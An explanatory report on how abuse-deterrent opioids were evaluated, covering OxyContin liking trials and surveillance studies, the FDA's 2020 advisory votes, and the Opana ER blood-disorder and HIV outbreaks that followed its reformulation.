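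The average reduction in liking for the new tablet was 31 percent, but individual results varied widely. Of the 28 volunteers who snorted both tablets, 12 had no reduction, while 10 had a reduction of at least 30 percent, including 8 with a reduction of at least half. The FDA's 2015 guidance describes an optional "responder" test, in which the company must show that more than half of all volunteers had at least a preset reduction. The OxyContin trial would have failed this test at any threshold, because only 16 of the 28 had any reduction, which is too few to show statistically that the true share exceeds half. The FDA may still have been right to accept the trial in 2013, since the test is secondary and the agency was also looking at the laboratory data and the other ratings, some of which fell much further.

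The 31 percent difference suggests that if similar people were offered both tablets already crushed, most of those with a preference would probably choose the original. It does not mean that 31 percent fewer people will snort OxyContin, or that those who do will snort it 31 percent less often. A score of 80 is still far above neutral, and 17 of the 29 volunteers who snorted the finely crushed new tablet reported euphoria, compared with 23 of 28 for the original. Someone who can get only the new tablet may well find it good enough to snort.

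### What the clinic leaves out

The trial makes the new tablet look better than it would outside it, partly because the volunteers were not dependent on opioids. A dependent person also takes opioids to hold off withdrawal, and the new tablet delivered about as much oxycodone in total as the old one. A liking score may therefore be a poor predictor of whether such a person would stop taking the new tablet.

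Volunteers snorted each preparation once, at a single dose. Outside the clinic, people have months to experiment with larger doses and other methods, and they talk to each other. Turk and colleagues expect that once someone finds a way around a tablet's defenses, the method will spread widely. A premarket test therefore measures a tablet's resistance to the methods that testers thought of.

A trial of snorting can't show whether a person who dislikes the new powder will stop or switch to another route. It also has no bearing on people who swallow the tablet whole, who may be a large group. Nadel and colleagues cite poison-center data from 2012 to 2016 in which 74 percent of calls about abuse of extended-release oxycodone alone involved swallowing it, though some of the people who swallowed it had probably crushed or chewed the tablet first.

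The clinic also offers no other drug. The money question in the OxyContin trial was hypothetical, and no volunteer had to choose between crushed OxyContin and heroin or an easily crushed, fast-acting oxycodone tablet. Comer and colleagues point out that availability, laws and cultural norms strongly influence abuse but are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. They recommend considering trials in which volunteers choose between drugs or work to obtain them, especially for tablets with supposed deterrent features. These trials model actual drug-taking more closely, but they are harder to run and less thoroughly validated than liking scales.

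The liking scores could also understate the deterrent effect. Volunteers received the powder ready to snort, so the trial left out the time and trouble of crushing a hard tablet, which could be the main reason some people give up.

The blinding was imperfect, and it is hard to say how much that mattered. Harris and colleagues used opaque containers with tubes already inserted, but acknowledged that they couldn't fully stop volunteers from comparing the treatments. Granules fell out of the nostrils of 10 of 29 people who took the finely crushed new tablet, compared with 2 of 28 for the original. Nasal congestion was also more common with the new tablet. Volunteers who guessed that they had the tamper-resistant product may have rated it lower for that reason. But congestion and lost powder are also effects of snorting the tablet outside a trial, and removing them would have hidden a real deterrent.

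### Weak designs and conflicting scores

Despite these gaps, liking trials have advantages over any study a company can run after launch. Researchers compare each volunteer's responses to treatments given in random order, so a police campaign or a change in prescribing can't explain the result. A trial also takes weeks or months instead of years, and it can show that a tablet fails before anyone outside the clinic has taken it.

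Some reformulated opioids fail these tests. Apadaz combines acetaminophen with a compound that the body converts into the opioid hydrocodone, which its maker hoped would deter abuse. Laboratory tests and volunteer trials gave no reason to expect less abuse by any route. The FDA approved Apadaz as a painkiller in 2018, with a label that describes the negative results. The morphine tablet Arymo ER passed some tests but not others. In a trial of abuse by mouth, volunteers liked it less than the comparison drug but were not significantly less willing to take it again. The FDA allowed claims about deterring injecting and snorting but concluded that the data did not support one about swallowing.

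A well-run trial is probably more informative when the new tablet fails than when it succeeds. If experienced users like the crushed new tablet as much as the old one, any deterrent effect has to come from the effort of crushing it, which laboratory staff can measure. A finding that they like it less leaves almost everything about their behavior outside the clinic unknown.

But sometimes one score suggests that a tablet deters abuse and another does not. For MNK-812, peak liking, the main measure, was 77.4, against 82.7 for ordinary oxycodone. That is a 16 percent reduction by the FDA's formula, but the trial was too imprecise to show that the true reduction was at least 10 percent (*p* = 0.14), so it did not show a deterrent effect on this measure. Yet willingness to take the drug again was only 46.4, against 77.0 for ordinary oxycodone and 50.1 for the placebo. FDA staff suggested that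 this was because the irritation was worst at 15 minutes and had largely faded after an hour, when the high arrived. On this account, volunteers eventually enjoyed the drug but, looking back, did not think the high had been worth the irritation.

Arymo ER had the opposite pattern. Volunteers liked it less, but their willingness to take it again did not clearly change. Willingness to take a drug again seems more relevant to a decision about abuse, since a person who snorts a tablet once and never again adds little to the public health problem. The FDA nevertheless recommends peak liking as the main measure, reasoning that it appears to correlate most directly with the potential for abuse.

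### Liking scores and actual abuse

Two expert papers from 2012 give different impressions of how well laboratory ratings correlate with actual abuse. Comer and colleagues wrote that the ratings have historically corresponded well with epidemiological estimates of abuse. Turk and colleagues wrote that the predictive validity of these studies "has not been systematically examined" and called for urgent research. The same initiative convened both groups, which shared some members. *Designing Opioids That Deter Abuse*, a review of the field, supports Turk and colleagues' view, stating that researchers can measure liking but don't know how to relate it directly to abuse.

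The two positions may be compatible. Comer and colleagues stress that the ratings are relative and rank drugs by appeal. The drugs people like most in a clinic are plausibly also the ones they abuse most outside it. Predicting how much abuse will fall when a company changes the tablet but keeps the same opioid is harder.

Turk and colleagues describe a case in which lower liking for a drug seems not to have predicted safer use. Some versions of the opioid buprenorphine include naloxone, which should spoil the effect if someone injects the mixture. In Finland, people who injected drugs liked the combination less than buprenorphine alone, and it sold for half the price on the street. But a case series from Malaysia suggested that the combination might be associated with more injected doses and more needle sharing. A case series is weak evidence, and the two countries differ in many ways, so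 these findings show only that lower liking and riskier use could coexist.

*Positive subjective measures in abuse liability studies and real-world nonmedical use* (2015) provides the most direct statistical check. It compares peak scores from published trials of different drugs with the share of Americans who had ever used each drug non-medically, adjusting for prescription volume, legal schedule and whether the drug was an opioid. A five-point lower score for overall liking was associated with a rate of non-medical use 0.25 percentage points lower (standard error 0.11). For liking "at this moment", the FDA's main measure, the difference was 0.10 percentage points (standard error 0.12), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

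These estimates are of little use for predicting the effect of reformulating OxyContin. Overall liking fell by 17.7 points in the snorting trial, which would imply a drop in the rate of non-medical use of about 0.9 percentage points, or 40 percent of the average rate in the sample. Peak liking fell by 13.6 points, which would imply a drop of 0.27 percentage points, or 11 percent. The two forecasts differ more than threefold, and the lower one could easily be zero. Neither is a proper forecast, because the estimates come from comparing different drugs rather than two versions of one drug. They also count anyone who has ever used the drug, and that number can't fall because a company changes its tablet.

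Researchers can also randomly assign people to different drugs and measure misuse itself. Turk and colleagues describe a trial in which more than 11,000 patients with chronic pain received the opioid tramadol, an ordinary anti-inflammatory painkiller or a product containing the opioid hydrocodone. Interviewers questioned them nine times over a year, and the patients knew that their doctors would not learn their individual answers. The rate of probable abuse or dependence was 2.7 percent for tramadol, 2.5 percent for the anti-inflammatory drugs and 4.9 percent for hydrocodone. Doctors could change the drug after the first prescription, which weakened the randomization, and the trial did not cover people who get tablets from friends or dealers. But it measured behavior over a year instead of a mark on a rating scale. A similar trial comparing a deterrent tablet with its ordinary version would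 come much closer to testing whether the deterrent reduces misuse, at least among patients.

Turk and colleagues would call a product "abuse-deterrent" only after good epidemiological studies had shown less abuse, and "likely abuse-deterrent" before that. The FDA's labels use "abuse-deterrent" earlier. By November 2018, no maker of a deterrent opioid had completed and submitted all the studies the FDA required after launch, and Nadel described the benefits to society as "theoretical". As of May 2026, the section on abuse deterrence in OxyContin's label still contained no data on abuse in the community, although Purdue and outside researchers had spent years tracking how people used the reformulated tablet.

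## Surveillance studies of OxyContin after its 2010 reformulation

By December 2010, four months after Purdue replaced the original OxyContin, the new version made up 91 percent of filled prescriptions for brand-name extended-release oxycodone, according to *Evaluating the effectiveness of reformulated extended-release oxycodone with abuse-deterrent properties* (2023), which Purdue funded. The quick switch gave researchers a clear date for comparing abuse before and after. But it happened everywhere at about the same time, so researchers couldn't use a region that still had the old tablet as a control.

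In 2016, the FDA settled on four studies that would meet the requirement it had set for Purdue when it approved the reformulation. All four were observational and used data that others had collected for different purposes.

### The four required studies

The table combines the results that MDedge reported with the FDA's conclusions, which Wolfe summarized for the agency's advisers in 2020. Non-oral abuse means taking the drug by routes other than swallowing, mainly snorting and injecting.

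| Data | Comparators | Result for OxyContin | FDA's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66,897 assessments of people evaluated for drug problems | Slow-release morphine, fast-acting hydrocodone, other strong opioids | Non-oral abuse down by up to 52% | Non-oral abuse fell; evidence on overall OxyContin abuse not compelling |
| 308,465 calls to poison centers | Opioids without deterrent features | Calls about intentional exposure down by up to 28% | Unclear whether the new tablet or general trends caused the fall |
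| 63,528 people entering treatment | Opioids without deterrent features | Abuse by any route down by up to 27% | Mixed, not compelling |
| Insurance claims for 297,836 OxyContin patients and 659,673 on comparators | Slow-release morphine, fentanyl patches, methadone | No evidence of an effect on overdose | No demonstrated reduction in overdose risk |

The assessments in the first row come from NAVIPPRO, a surveillance system that collects data from treatment centers and similar sites. People fill in a computer questionnaire that shows photographs of pills and asks what they abused in the past 30 days and how they took it. The researchers compared the two years before July 2010 with the four years from January 2011, leaving out the six months of the switch to the new formulation.

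The 52 percent figure is the largest of several estimates. The researchers fitted one trend line to the quarters before the reformulation and another to the quarters after it. The share of people reporting non-oral OxyContin abuse was 52.1 percent lower at the start of the second line than at the end of the first. The average share after the reformulation was 30.7 percent lower than the average before it, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 9.5 to 46.9 percent. The change in the average is the better basis for a claim about a lasting reduction.

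The poison-center data come from RADARS, another surveillance system, which covers over 90 percent of the US population. The FDA's *Data and Methods for Evaluating the Impact of Opioid Formulations* (2017) notes that probably only a small fraction of abuse and overdose events lead to a call, and that a call is unlikely when someone dies quickly and alone. In a comment to the agency, RADARS System replied that its statistical models do not need complete counts. That is right as long as the fraction stays the same. If 5 percent of events lead to a call every year, a 20 percent drop in events will produce a 20 percent drop in calls. But the FDA had evidence that people were changing how they used poison centers, which could raise or lower the number of calls even if abuse stayed the same.

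The study of people entering treatment had no information on how they took the drug. Its total included people who swallowed the tablets, so it could miss a fall in snorting and injecting.

### The overdose study

Beachler, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of the Effect of the OxyContin® Reformulation*, published the insurance study. They linked claims to the national death index, which allowed them to count fatal overdoses as well as nonfatal ones, and compared the change in overdose rates among OxyContin patients with the change among patients on other opioids. Their main measure was

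ratio = (comparator rate after / comparator rate before) ÷ (OxyContin rate after / OxyContin rate before).

A ratio above 1 favors the new OxyContin. In Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, the ratios ranged from 0.90 to 1.05, depending on the comparator, and among commercially insured patients from 1.10 to 1.22. If the comparator's overdose rate had stayed level, a ratio of 1.22 would mean OxyContin's rate fell by 18 percent. Beachler and colleagues concluded that they had detected no overall effect.

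The ratios were larger, at 1.06 to 1.30 in Medicaid and 1.64 to 1.85 among the commercially insured, when the analysis counted only the time in which a patient was taking a single opioid. This could reflect a real benefit that other opioids had obscured in the full data, or a change in who took OxyContin. If patients who wanted to crush their tablets moved to fast-acting oxycodone, OxyContin's overdose rate would fall even if nobody became safer.

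The overall result is also weak evidence that the new tablet had no effect on overdose. Insurance claims cover people with prescriptions, but many people who abuse opioids get them from friends or dealers, so the study largely missed the people whose behavior the new tablet was most likely to change. Claims data also don't identify which opioid caused an overdose, except for methadone.

Small studies of overdose are also limited because overdoses are rare among patients. *Abuse-deterrent formulations and opioid-related harms in North Carolina, 2010-2018* followed privately insured patients for six months and recorded 18 overdoses. The rate among those starting an abuse-deterrent opioid was 0.87 times the rate among those starting an ordinary one, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 3.24, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about three quarters to a tripling.

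### Why non-oral abuse was easier to show

Because people can still swallow the new tablet whole, a drop in non-oral abuse may barely change total abuse. Suppose 100 people abuse OxyContin, 60 by snorting or injecting and 40 only by swallowing. After the reformulation, non-oral abuse falls by 30 percent, from 60 people to 42. If 12 of the 18 people who stopped snorting or injecting now swallow the tablets and the other 6 stop abusing them, total abuse falls by only 6 percent, from 100 people to 94. Ordinary changes in the opioid market could hide a drop that small or cause one.

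Other changes during this period could also have reduced OxyContin abuse, any of them without a new tablet. When the new tablet arrived, health authorities were starting campaigns against opioid abuse, more treatment centers were opening, and police were closing "pill mills", clinics that sold opioid prescriptions with little medical reason. US opioid prescriptions peaked at 260 million in 2012 and had fallen by 41 percent by 2019.

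The FDA framed the question as whether abuse was lower "than it would have been without the introduction of the product". Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so researchers estimate it using other drugs for comparison, and the estimate depends heavily on which drug they choose. The raw numbers in the NAVIPPRO study illustrate this. The table shows its reports of non-oral abuse, converted to averages per quarter.

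| Drug | Reports per quarter, before | Reports per quarter, after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OxyContin | 124 | 179 | +45% |
| Other strong opioids | 241 | 381 | +59% |
| Fast-acting hydrocodone | 103 | 251 | +144% |
| Slow-release morphine | 11 | 40 | +256% |

Reports of OxyContin abuse rose, but the share of assessed people who reported it fell because the number assessed grew faster. That growth affects the counts for every drug, so it cancels out when one drug is compared with another. If OxyContin reports had grown as fast as hydrocodone reports, there would have been about 302 per quarter, and the actual number is 41 percent below that. The shortfall is 59 percent when OxyContin is compared with morphine, and only 9 percent when it is compared with the other strong opioids.

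This rough calculation ignores how much of each drug pharmacies dispensed. When the researchers adjusted for that, the rate of abuse rose for the other strong opioids and fell for OxyContin, so the gap was wider than 9 percent. Adjustment can't remove other flaws in the comparison. The group of other strong opioids included slow-release oxymorphone, whose branded version, Opana ER, also became crush-resistant in early 2012. Morphine had only 90 reports in the two years before the switch. Of the people who abused morphine by non-oral routes, 76 percent had a history of injecting prescription opioids, compared with 31 to 54 percent for the other drugs, so they may have responded differently to police action or new treatment centers.

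### Adjusting for the number of tablets dispensed

The FDA and the Purdue-funded researchers disagree about which denominator to use for abuse rates. The FDA considers it critical to adjust for the amount of a drug that pharmacies dispense, and prefers to count individual tablets because each tablet is an opportunity for abuse.

*Evaluating the effectiveness of reformulated extended-release oxycodone with abuse-deterrent properties* argues that the new tablet may itself have reduced prescriptions. If people who used to crush OxyContin stopped asking doctors for it, pharmacies would dispense fewer tablets, and the rate of abuse per tablet dispensed would understate the benefit. This objection is sound, and the FDA acknowledges that a reformulation can reduce demand in this way. Reporting results both with and without an adjustment for tablets dispensed is probably the best available answer.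 In the NAVIPPRO study, the average reduction was similar on both measures, at 30.7 percent per assessment and 29.3 percent after the adjustment, but the immediate drop was 52.1 percent per assessment and only 32.2 percent after the adjustment.

### Self-selected samples and misreported tablets

Neither treatment centers nor poison centers provide a random sample of people who abuse opioids. People enter the data when they seek help or a court sends them to a program, and courts and funding rules change over time. Treatment centers also join and leave the surveillance networks. If a network adds centers in states where OxyContin was never popular, its average rate of OxyContin abuse will fall.

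To keep the set of sites constant, the NAVIPPRO researchers used only those that had contributed data in every quarter, which left 34 sites in 10 states. When they relaxed this rule, they had 175 sites in 23 states. The estimates for OxyContin stayed about the same, but those for the comparison drugs varied. The decline in reported OxyContin abuse therefore seems fairly robust, but its size relative to changes in abuse of other drugs is less certain. The kinds of people who visit the same sites could also have changed over time.

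Many people also don't know which tablet they took. *How did you know you got the right pill?* (Green, Griffel and colleagues, 2015) examined NAVIPPRO answers from December 2010 to January 2014. Of the people who reported abusing any OxyContin, 57 percent reported the old version, even though pharmacies had almost stopped dispensing it by the start of that period. Some may have had leftover or counterfeit tablets. Green and colleagues estimated that up to 20 percent of people who used prescription opioids non-medically may have misidentified these and other products.

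Confusing old OxyContin with new did not bias the results of the required NAVIPPRO study, because the researchers counted both as OxyContin. Confusing OxyContin with another drug is a more serious problem. If people make this mistake equally often before and after the reformulation, the measured effect will usually be smaller than the real one. But if some people called any oxycodone tablet "OxyContin" before 2010, and news about the hard new tablet later taught them the difference, reports of OxyContin abuse would fall even if everyone kept taking the same drugs. The FDA suspected from its own reviews that such errors were substantial and varied with the order in which a questionnaire listed the products.

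### Purdue's case and its critics

Purdue had made its case for the new tablet before the required studies were complete. *The effect of an abuse-deterrent opioid formulation (OxyContin) on opioid abuse-related outcomes* (2016), by Coplan and colleagues, some of them Purdue employees, brought together ten studies. It reported that, after adjusting for prescriptions, OxyContin abuse had fallen by 48 percent in poison-center data and 32 percent in a national treatment system. Its most persuasive evidence was that OxyContin abuse fell about two years earlier, and by more, than abuse of opioids without deterrent features, and that it fell more by non-oral routes than by mouth, as one would expect from a tablet that is hard to crush. A police campaign against pill mills would not obviously produce that pattern.

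Other parts of the paper were weaker. Coplan and colleagues reported a 50 percent fall in "doctor-shopping" (getting prescriptions from several doctors), but the FDA doesn't accept this as a meaningful measure of abuse. They also reported a 65 percent fall in overdose deaths, based on reports to the manufacturer, but these reports are voluntary and publicity about a drug affects their number. Beachler and colleagues later counted overdoses from insurance and death records, with other opioids as comparators, and found little or no difference overall.

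Wolfe, speaking for Public Citizen, argued that the required studies had failed to show a public benefit and questioned whether deterrent opioids had a net benefit. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, FDA staff called the evidence on non-oral abuse "fairly compelling", but mainly for people with advanced substance use disorders. They also thought that switching to other opioids, including heroin, might have more than offset any reduction in overdoses from the new tablet.

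Purdue and its critics disagreed less about the data than about which claim mattered. The Purdue-funded NAVIPPRO paper states that nobody expected the new tablet to reduce overall opioid abuse. That is a reasonable defense of a crush-resistant tablet, but the FDA had also required Purdue to study addiction, overdose and death, and the evidence that the tablet reduced them was poor.

### The votes of September 2020

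Two FDA advisory committees met jointly on September 10 and 11, 2020, to discuss whether the four studies, together with published research, had demonstrated a "meaningful reduction" in abuse, misuse and overdose (FDA, *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee*, 2020). Purdue's speakers included Alexander Walker, a co-author of the overdose study, and Richard Dart, who ran RADARS. FDA epidemiologists then presented their own reviews of all four studies.

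The committees voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the new tablet had meaningfully reduced non-oral abuse of OxyContin. Only two of the 28 members agreed that it had reduced overall abuse, and only one that it had reduced overdose. Accounts of the overdose vote differ slightly. Awesome Capital's *FDA Panel* (2020), a blog's copy of a press report, gives 26 to 1 against with one abstention, while the newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills* gives 26 to 2 against for both overall abuse and overdose. The newsletter seems to have treated the two votes as one, but the difference doesn't change either outcome.

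Most members who voted yes on non-oral abuse cited the NAVIPPRO study, but few rated the evidence as better than moderate. Sonia Hernandez-Diaz, the Harvard epidemiologist who chaired the meeting, said that part of the fall might reflect the general decline in opioid use. Other members worried that people had moved from snorting and injecting to swallowing. The committees did not agree on how large a reduction had to be to count as meaningful, so a yes vote did not endorse a particular figure.

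The majority's answer on non-oral abuse seems right. This abuse dropped soon after the reformulation, the drop was specific to the routes the tablet was built to block, and the comparators did not follow the same course. There was no similar combination of evidence for overall abuse or overdose.

### Why the answer took ten years

Waiting for people's behavior to change was not the main reason for the slow pace. The NAVIPPRO study used data up to December 2014, and the overdose study used data up to September 2015, five years before the vote.

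Part of the delay came from Purdue's first attempt to get a stronger label. The company applied to add evidence of reduced abuse in the community but withdrew the application, according to *‘Real World’ Opioid Abuse Data On OxyContin Again Under Review*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet. The FDA also canceled an advisory meeting planned for 2015 and did not define the four final studies until the following year.

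The methods were also new. In July 2017, the FDA held a two-day workshop on how to measure the effect of abuse-deterrent opioids, and the choice of outcomes, denominators and comparators was still open. The FDA's advisers repeatedly asked for the results. Pink Sheet's *Where Is OxyContin Abuse Deterrent Data?* reported that Purdue had submitted two of the four studies when they asked in November 2018. The FDA had all four by January 2020.

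Wolfe called the wait inexcusable. Some committee members were also frustrated by the data researchers had failed to collect. Jon Zibbell, a public health scientist at RTI International who voted no on non-oral abuse, said with so many years available, researchers "could have done some amazing studies" of how abuse changed after the reformulation.

In its 2017 workshop paper, the FDA expressed interest in other study designs, namely surveys with random samples, research among people who use drugs on the street, and cohort studies, which follow the same people over time. A cohort of people who were already crushing OxyContin before August 2010 would have been especially useful, because researchers could have asked each of them a year later whether they had stopped, started swallowing the tablets or changed drugs. The required studies compared groups of different people at different times,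 so they could measure a fall in OxyContin abuse but not show what had happened to those who gave it up. Researchers can't recruit that cohort now because the old tablet is gone and memories of 2009 are unreliable.

The FDA did not ask the committees to vote on the label. After their 20 to 7 vote, the agency said it would consider its next steps, and Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Abuse Deterrent Formulation Voted Beneficial By FDA Panel, But Questions Remain* listed a label change as one option. By May 2026, the vote had not led to a change in the label's section on abuse deterrence. The FDA has acted faster on other observational research. In May 2025, advisers reviewed two other required studies, which measured the risks of long-term opioid use in patients, and by the end of July the FDA (2025) had decided to add the findings to opioid labels.

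## Outbreak investigations and the withdrawal of Opana ER

The FDA took ten years to reach a conclusion about reformulated OxyContin. It issued a safety warning about Opana ER, an oxymorphone tablet, within eight months of Endo making it crush-resistant in February 2012, because a kidney specialist in Tennessee had noticed something unusual.

### Fifteen patients in Tennessee

On August 13, 2012, a specialist told Tennessee's health department about three patients with unexplained thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura (TTP). In this disorder, clots form in the smallest blood vessels, red blood cells break apart and the number of platelets falls. All three patients injected drugs and lived in a rural part of northeast Tennessee. The department asked infectious disease specialists, dialysis centers and the regional poison center about similar cases, and by the end of October it knew of 15. *Thrombotic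 Thrombocytopenic Purpura (TTP)–Like Illness Associated with Intravenous Opana ER Abuse* (Marder, Kirschke and colleagues, 2013) reports that none of the patients died, but 12 needed plasmapheresis, in which a machine separates out the blood plasma.

TTP affects about one person in 100,000 each year, so a county of 50,000 people would have a case about every two years. Seven of the 15 patients came from the same rural county. If the new tablet had instead caused a few more overdoses, which are common among people who inject opioids, doctors probably wouldn't have noticed a pattern.

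The department ran a case-control study to test the suspicion that Opana ER was involved. In this design, investigators compare the past behavior of people who are already ill with that of similar people who are not, called controls. The controls here were 28 patients at a methadone clinic who had injected drugs in the previous six months.

| | Had injected new Opana ER | Had not |
| --- | --- | --- |
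| Patients with the blood disorder | 14 | 1 |
| Controls | 8 | 20 |

The odds of having injected the new tablet were 14 to 1 among patients and 8 to 20, or 0.4, among controls. Dividing 14 by 0.4 gives an odds ratio of 35.0, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 3.9 to 312.1.

The interval is so wide because only one patient had not reported injecting the drug. The standard formula works on the logarithm of the odds ratio, whose standard error is

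√(1/14 + 1/1 + 1/8 + 1/20) ≈ 1.12.

The single patient contributes the term 1/1, which is about 80 percent of the sum under the square root. If two patients had denied injecting the new tablet, the odds ratio would have been about 16, and if none had, it would have been infinite. The one patient who did not mention the drug to investigators had told health-care providers about using it.

The study therefore gives strong evidence of a link but almost no information about its size. Even the lower end of the interval is nearly a fourfold increase in the odds, which was enough to justify a warning. But nobody could use the study to predict how many people would fall ill, because an odds ratio is a relative measure and the investigators did not know how many people in Tennessee injected Opana ER.

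The interval also accounts only for chance. People at a methadone clinic are in treatment, so they may have had less contact with the new tablet than other people who inject drugs, which would inflate the odds ratio. Seven patients had sepsis, which can produce similar changes in the blood. Without them, the odds ratio was 17.5, with an interval from 1.8 to 166. Contamination by dealers was another possible explanation, although at least two patients had got their tablets by prescription from a licensed pharmacy.

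Tennessee alerted other health agencies on August 23, ten days after the specialist's report. The FDA warned the public on October 11, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) followed on October 26.

### The ingredient that made the tablet hard

Marder and colleagues could not identify the component responsible, but the new tablet contained polyethylene oxide and the old one did not. Polyethylene oxide also hardens the new OxyContin. In an earlier study, injected polyethylene oxide had lowered platelet counts in rats. Nobody had studied what the new tablet would do to people who injected it.

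Endo had tested its new tablet for abuse by snorting, with good results. Fields (2017), in *Regulatory History of Opana ER*, and other FDA staff described the trial in slides for the agency's advisers. The 38 volunteers gave the manipulated tablet a peak liking score of 70.3, compared with 87.8 for pure oxymorphone powder, a reduction of 46 percent by the FDA's formula. Later data confirmed the snorting result, but the trial was not designed to detect harm from injection.

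FDA scientists later injected guinea pigs with the tablet's inactive ingredients, without any opioid. The injections broke apart the animals' red blood cells and damaged their kidneys, mainly because of the polyethylene oxide, and higher doses did more harm. This is better evidence of cause than the case-control study, because it does not depend on what patients remember or admit. *Thrombotic Microangiopathy Secondary to Intravenous Abuse of Opana® ER*, a later case report, adds that injected oxymorphone alone has no known link to the disorder.

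The FDA's database of adverse events held 29 reported cases from the new tablet's approval in December 2011 to March 2013, and the agency counted 30 more by June 2016. Of those 30, 17 came from North Carolina and 3 from Tennessee. This doesn't show that the risk was higher in North Carolina, because a case is reported only if a doctor recognizes the disorder, asks about injecting and files the paperwork. The FDA says these reports can't be used to calculate how often a harm occurs.

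### HIV in southeastern Indiana

In January 2015, health workers in Indiana traced 11 new HIV infections to one rural county, which normally reported fewer than five a year. *Community Outbreak of HIV Infection Linked to Injection Drug Use of Oxymorphone* (Conrad, Bradley and colleagues, 2015) reports 135 infections by April 21, in a community of 4,200 people. By November the count had reached 181. Genetic tests showed that nearly all the viruses examined were closely related, so a single strain had spread quickly among people who shared syringes.

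Of the first 135 patients, 108 said they injected drugs, and all 108 named oxymorphone as their drug of choice. They reported injecting 4 to 15 times a day, with up to six partners at a time, and sometimes three generations of a family injected together.

The CDC sent researchers to find out why the virus had spread so fast. Between June and September 2015, they held focus groups with 31 people who injected drugs and private interviews with 25. In *CDC Outbreak Investigations Involving OPANA® ER*, Brooks (2017) separated the risks of any opioid from those specific to oxymorphone or the new tablet.

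| Source of the risk | Characteristic | Effect on infection risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any opioid | Addictive, wears off within hours | Several injecting sessions a day |
| Oxymorphone | Very potent | More intense withdrawal |
| New Opana ER | Hard to crush | People moved from snorting to injecting |
| New Opana ER | Turns to gel when wet | More injections per session |
| New Opana ER | High street price | People pooled money and shared equipment |

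Several people described the first of the tablet's effects, including one who had snorted Opana before the change and said the new version "pretty much forced me to have to inject". A whole tablet could cost $200, and two or three people would split a quarter of one.

These interviews are good evidence of how the new tablet could raise the risk of infection, but they can't show how often it did. The researchers recruited only people who had injected drugs in the past year, so the sample left out people who gave up Opana ER because it was too hard to snort and people who switched to swallowing another drug.

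Accounts also differ on which tablet people used. Conrad and colleagues wrote in May 2015 that it was most often a 40-milligram tablet "not designed to resist crushing or dissolving". That would fit generic copies of the old Opana ER, on sale since January 2013, and would mean the reformulation was largely not to blame for the outbreak. But most people in the CDC interviews described the new brand-name tablet accurately without needing a photograph, and 22 of the 25 interviewed privately said it was the main drug they injected. The later account, based on these interviews, is probably more reliable because the researchers asked about the tablet in detail, while the May 2015 report appeared when investigators were still tracing contacts. Some people may well have used both.

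The new tablet could not have caused the outbreak alone, even if everyone used it, because HIV also had to reach the county and people then had to share syringes. Indiana law prohibited syringe exchanges until the governor declared an emergency in March 2015. The county was poor and had limited access to health care. It had also lacked free HIV testing since a clinic closed in 2013, so people could pass on the virus for months without knowing they had it. Clean syringes and regular testing would probably have kept the outbreak much smaller, whichever tablet people injected.

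People also injected Opana before the reformulation. Brooks described to the FDA's advisers a 2011 hepatitis C investigation in New York State in which 58 people reported injecting Opana and 21 reported injecting OxyContin. None of the Indiana patients developed the blood disorder seen in Tennessee. FDA staff did not know why, but suggested that people might have prepared the tablets differently.

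### From snorting to injecting

The outbreaks did not show whether the new tablet had changed behavior nationally or only in a few places. By March 2017, the FDA had data from the same kinds of surveillance systems it used for OxyContin. The table shows calls to poison centers about abuse of Opana ER.

| | 2010–2011 | July 2013–June 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All abuse calls | 290 | 190 |
| Snorting or inhaling | 98 (34%) | 39 (21%) |
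| Injecting | 19 (7%) | 53 (28%) |
| Snorting or inhaling, per quarter | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| Injecting, per quarter | 2.4 | 4.4 |

The share of calls that involved injecting quadrupled, but part of that rise would have occurred even if nobody had switched, because when people stop snorting a drug, those who inject it become a larger share of the remaining users. The quarterly counts avoid this problem. Calls about injecting nearly doubled, from a low base, while calls about snorting fell by nine a quarter, so most of the fall in snorting calls was not matched by a rise in injecting calls. This does not prove that the people who stopped snorting the drug stopped abusing opioids, since they could have moved to another drug, and about a fifth of the calls had no information on route.

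Treatment centers recorded a similar shift. Among people entering treatment who had abused Opana ER in the past month, the share who injected it rose from 17.2 percent in late 2011 to 38.1 percent after the reformulation. Among everyone entering treatment, the share who injected Opana ER rose from 0.8 to 1.5 percent.

Such data can easily mislead about rates, as the NAVIPPRO assessments show. The network of sites changed a great deal between the three years before the reformulation and the three years after the transition. Assessments in Tennessee, where Opana ER abuse was unusually common, rose from 4,695 to 20,964. The percentages here are calculated from the counts in the FDA's slides.

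| Assessments reporting Opana ER abuse | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tennessee | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| All other states | 0.58% | 0.29% |
| Whole network | 0.76% | 1.00% |

Abuse appears to rise by about a third across the whole network, yet it fell both in Tennessee and in the other states combined. The total rose only because Tennessee made up a much larger share of the later sample, an example of Simpson's paradox. Both falls are uncertain, because another 532 people in the later period said they had abused the old Opana ER, and some of them had probably taken the new one. As in the OxyContin study, a separate analysis covered only the sites that had contributed throughout, of which there were 53. FDA staff also looked at Tennessee on its own.

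The shift from snorting to injecting held up under these checks. It appeared in and outside Tennessee and in several data sources, and comparable opioids had no shift of that size. FDA staff called the evidence that the reformulation had caused it "compelling". There was also a plausible reason why the same shift had not occurred with OxyContin. Only about 10 percent of a swallowed dose of oxymorphone reaches the bloodstream, so a person who could no longer snort Opana ER had little to gain from swallowing it.

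Staff were less sure that the reformulation had increased injecting overall. Injection of Opana ER had begun to rise before 2012, and a few areas, especially in Appalachia, seemed to account for most of the increase. After the change, people injected generic slow-release oxymorphone, which was not crush-resistant, at a similar rate per tablet dispensed to reformulated Opana ER.

### The vote and the withdrawal

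The FDA refused Endo a deterrence claim in 2013, and Endo applied again in January 2016, this time only for snorting. The agency planned an advisory meeting because it was worried about users' move to injecting, but Endo withdrew the application that August and the FDA canceled the meeting. When two advisory committees met on March 13 and 14, 2017, Endo was no longer asking for a claim, and the committees considered whether the drug should stay on sale.

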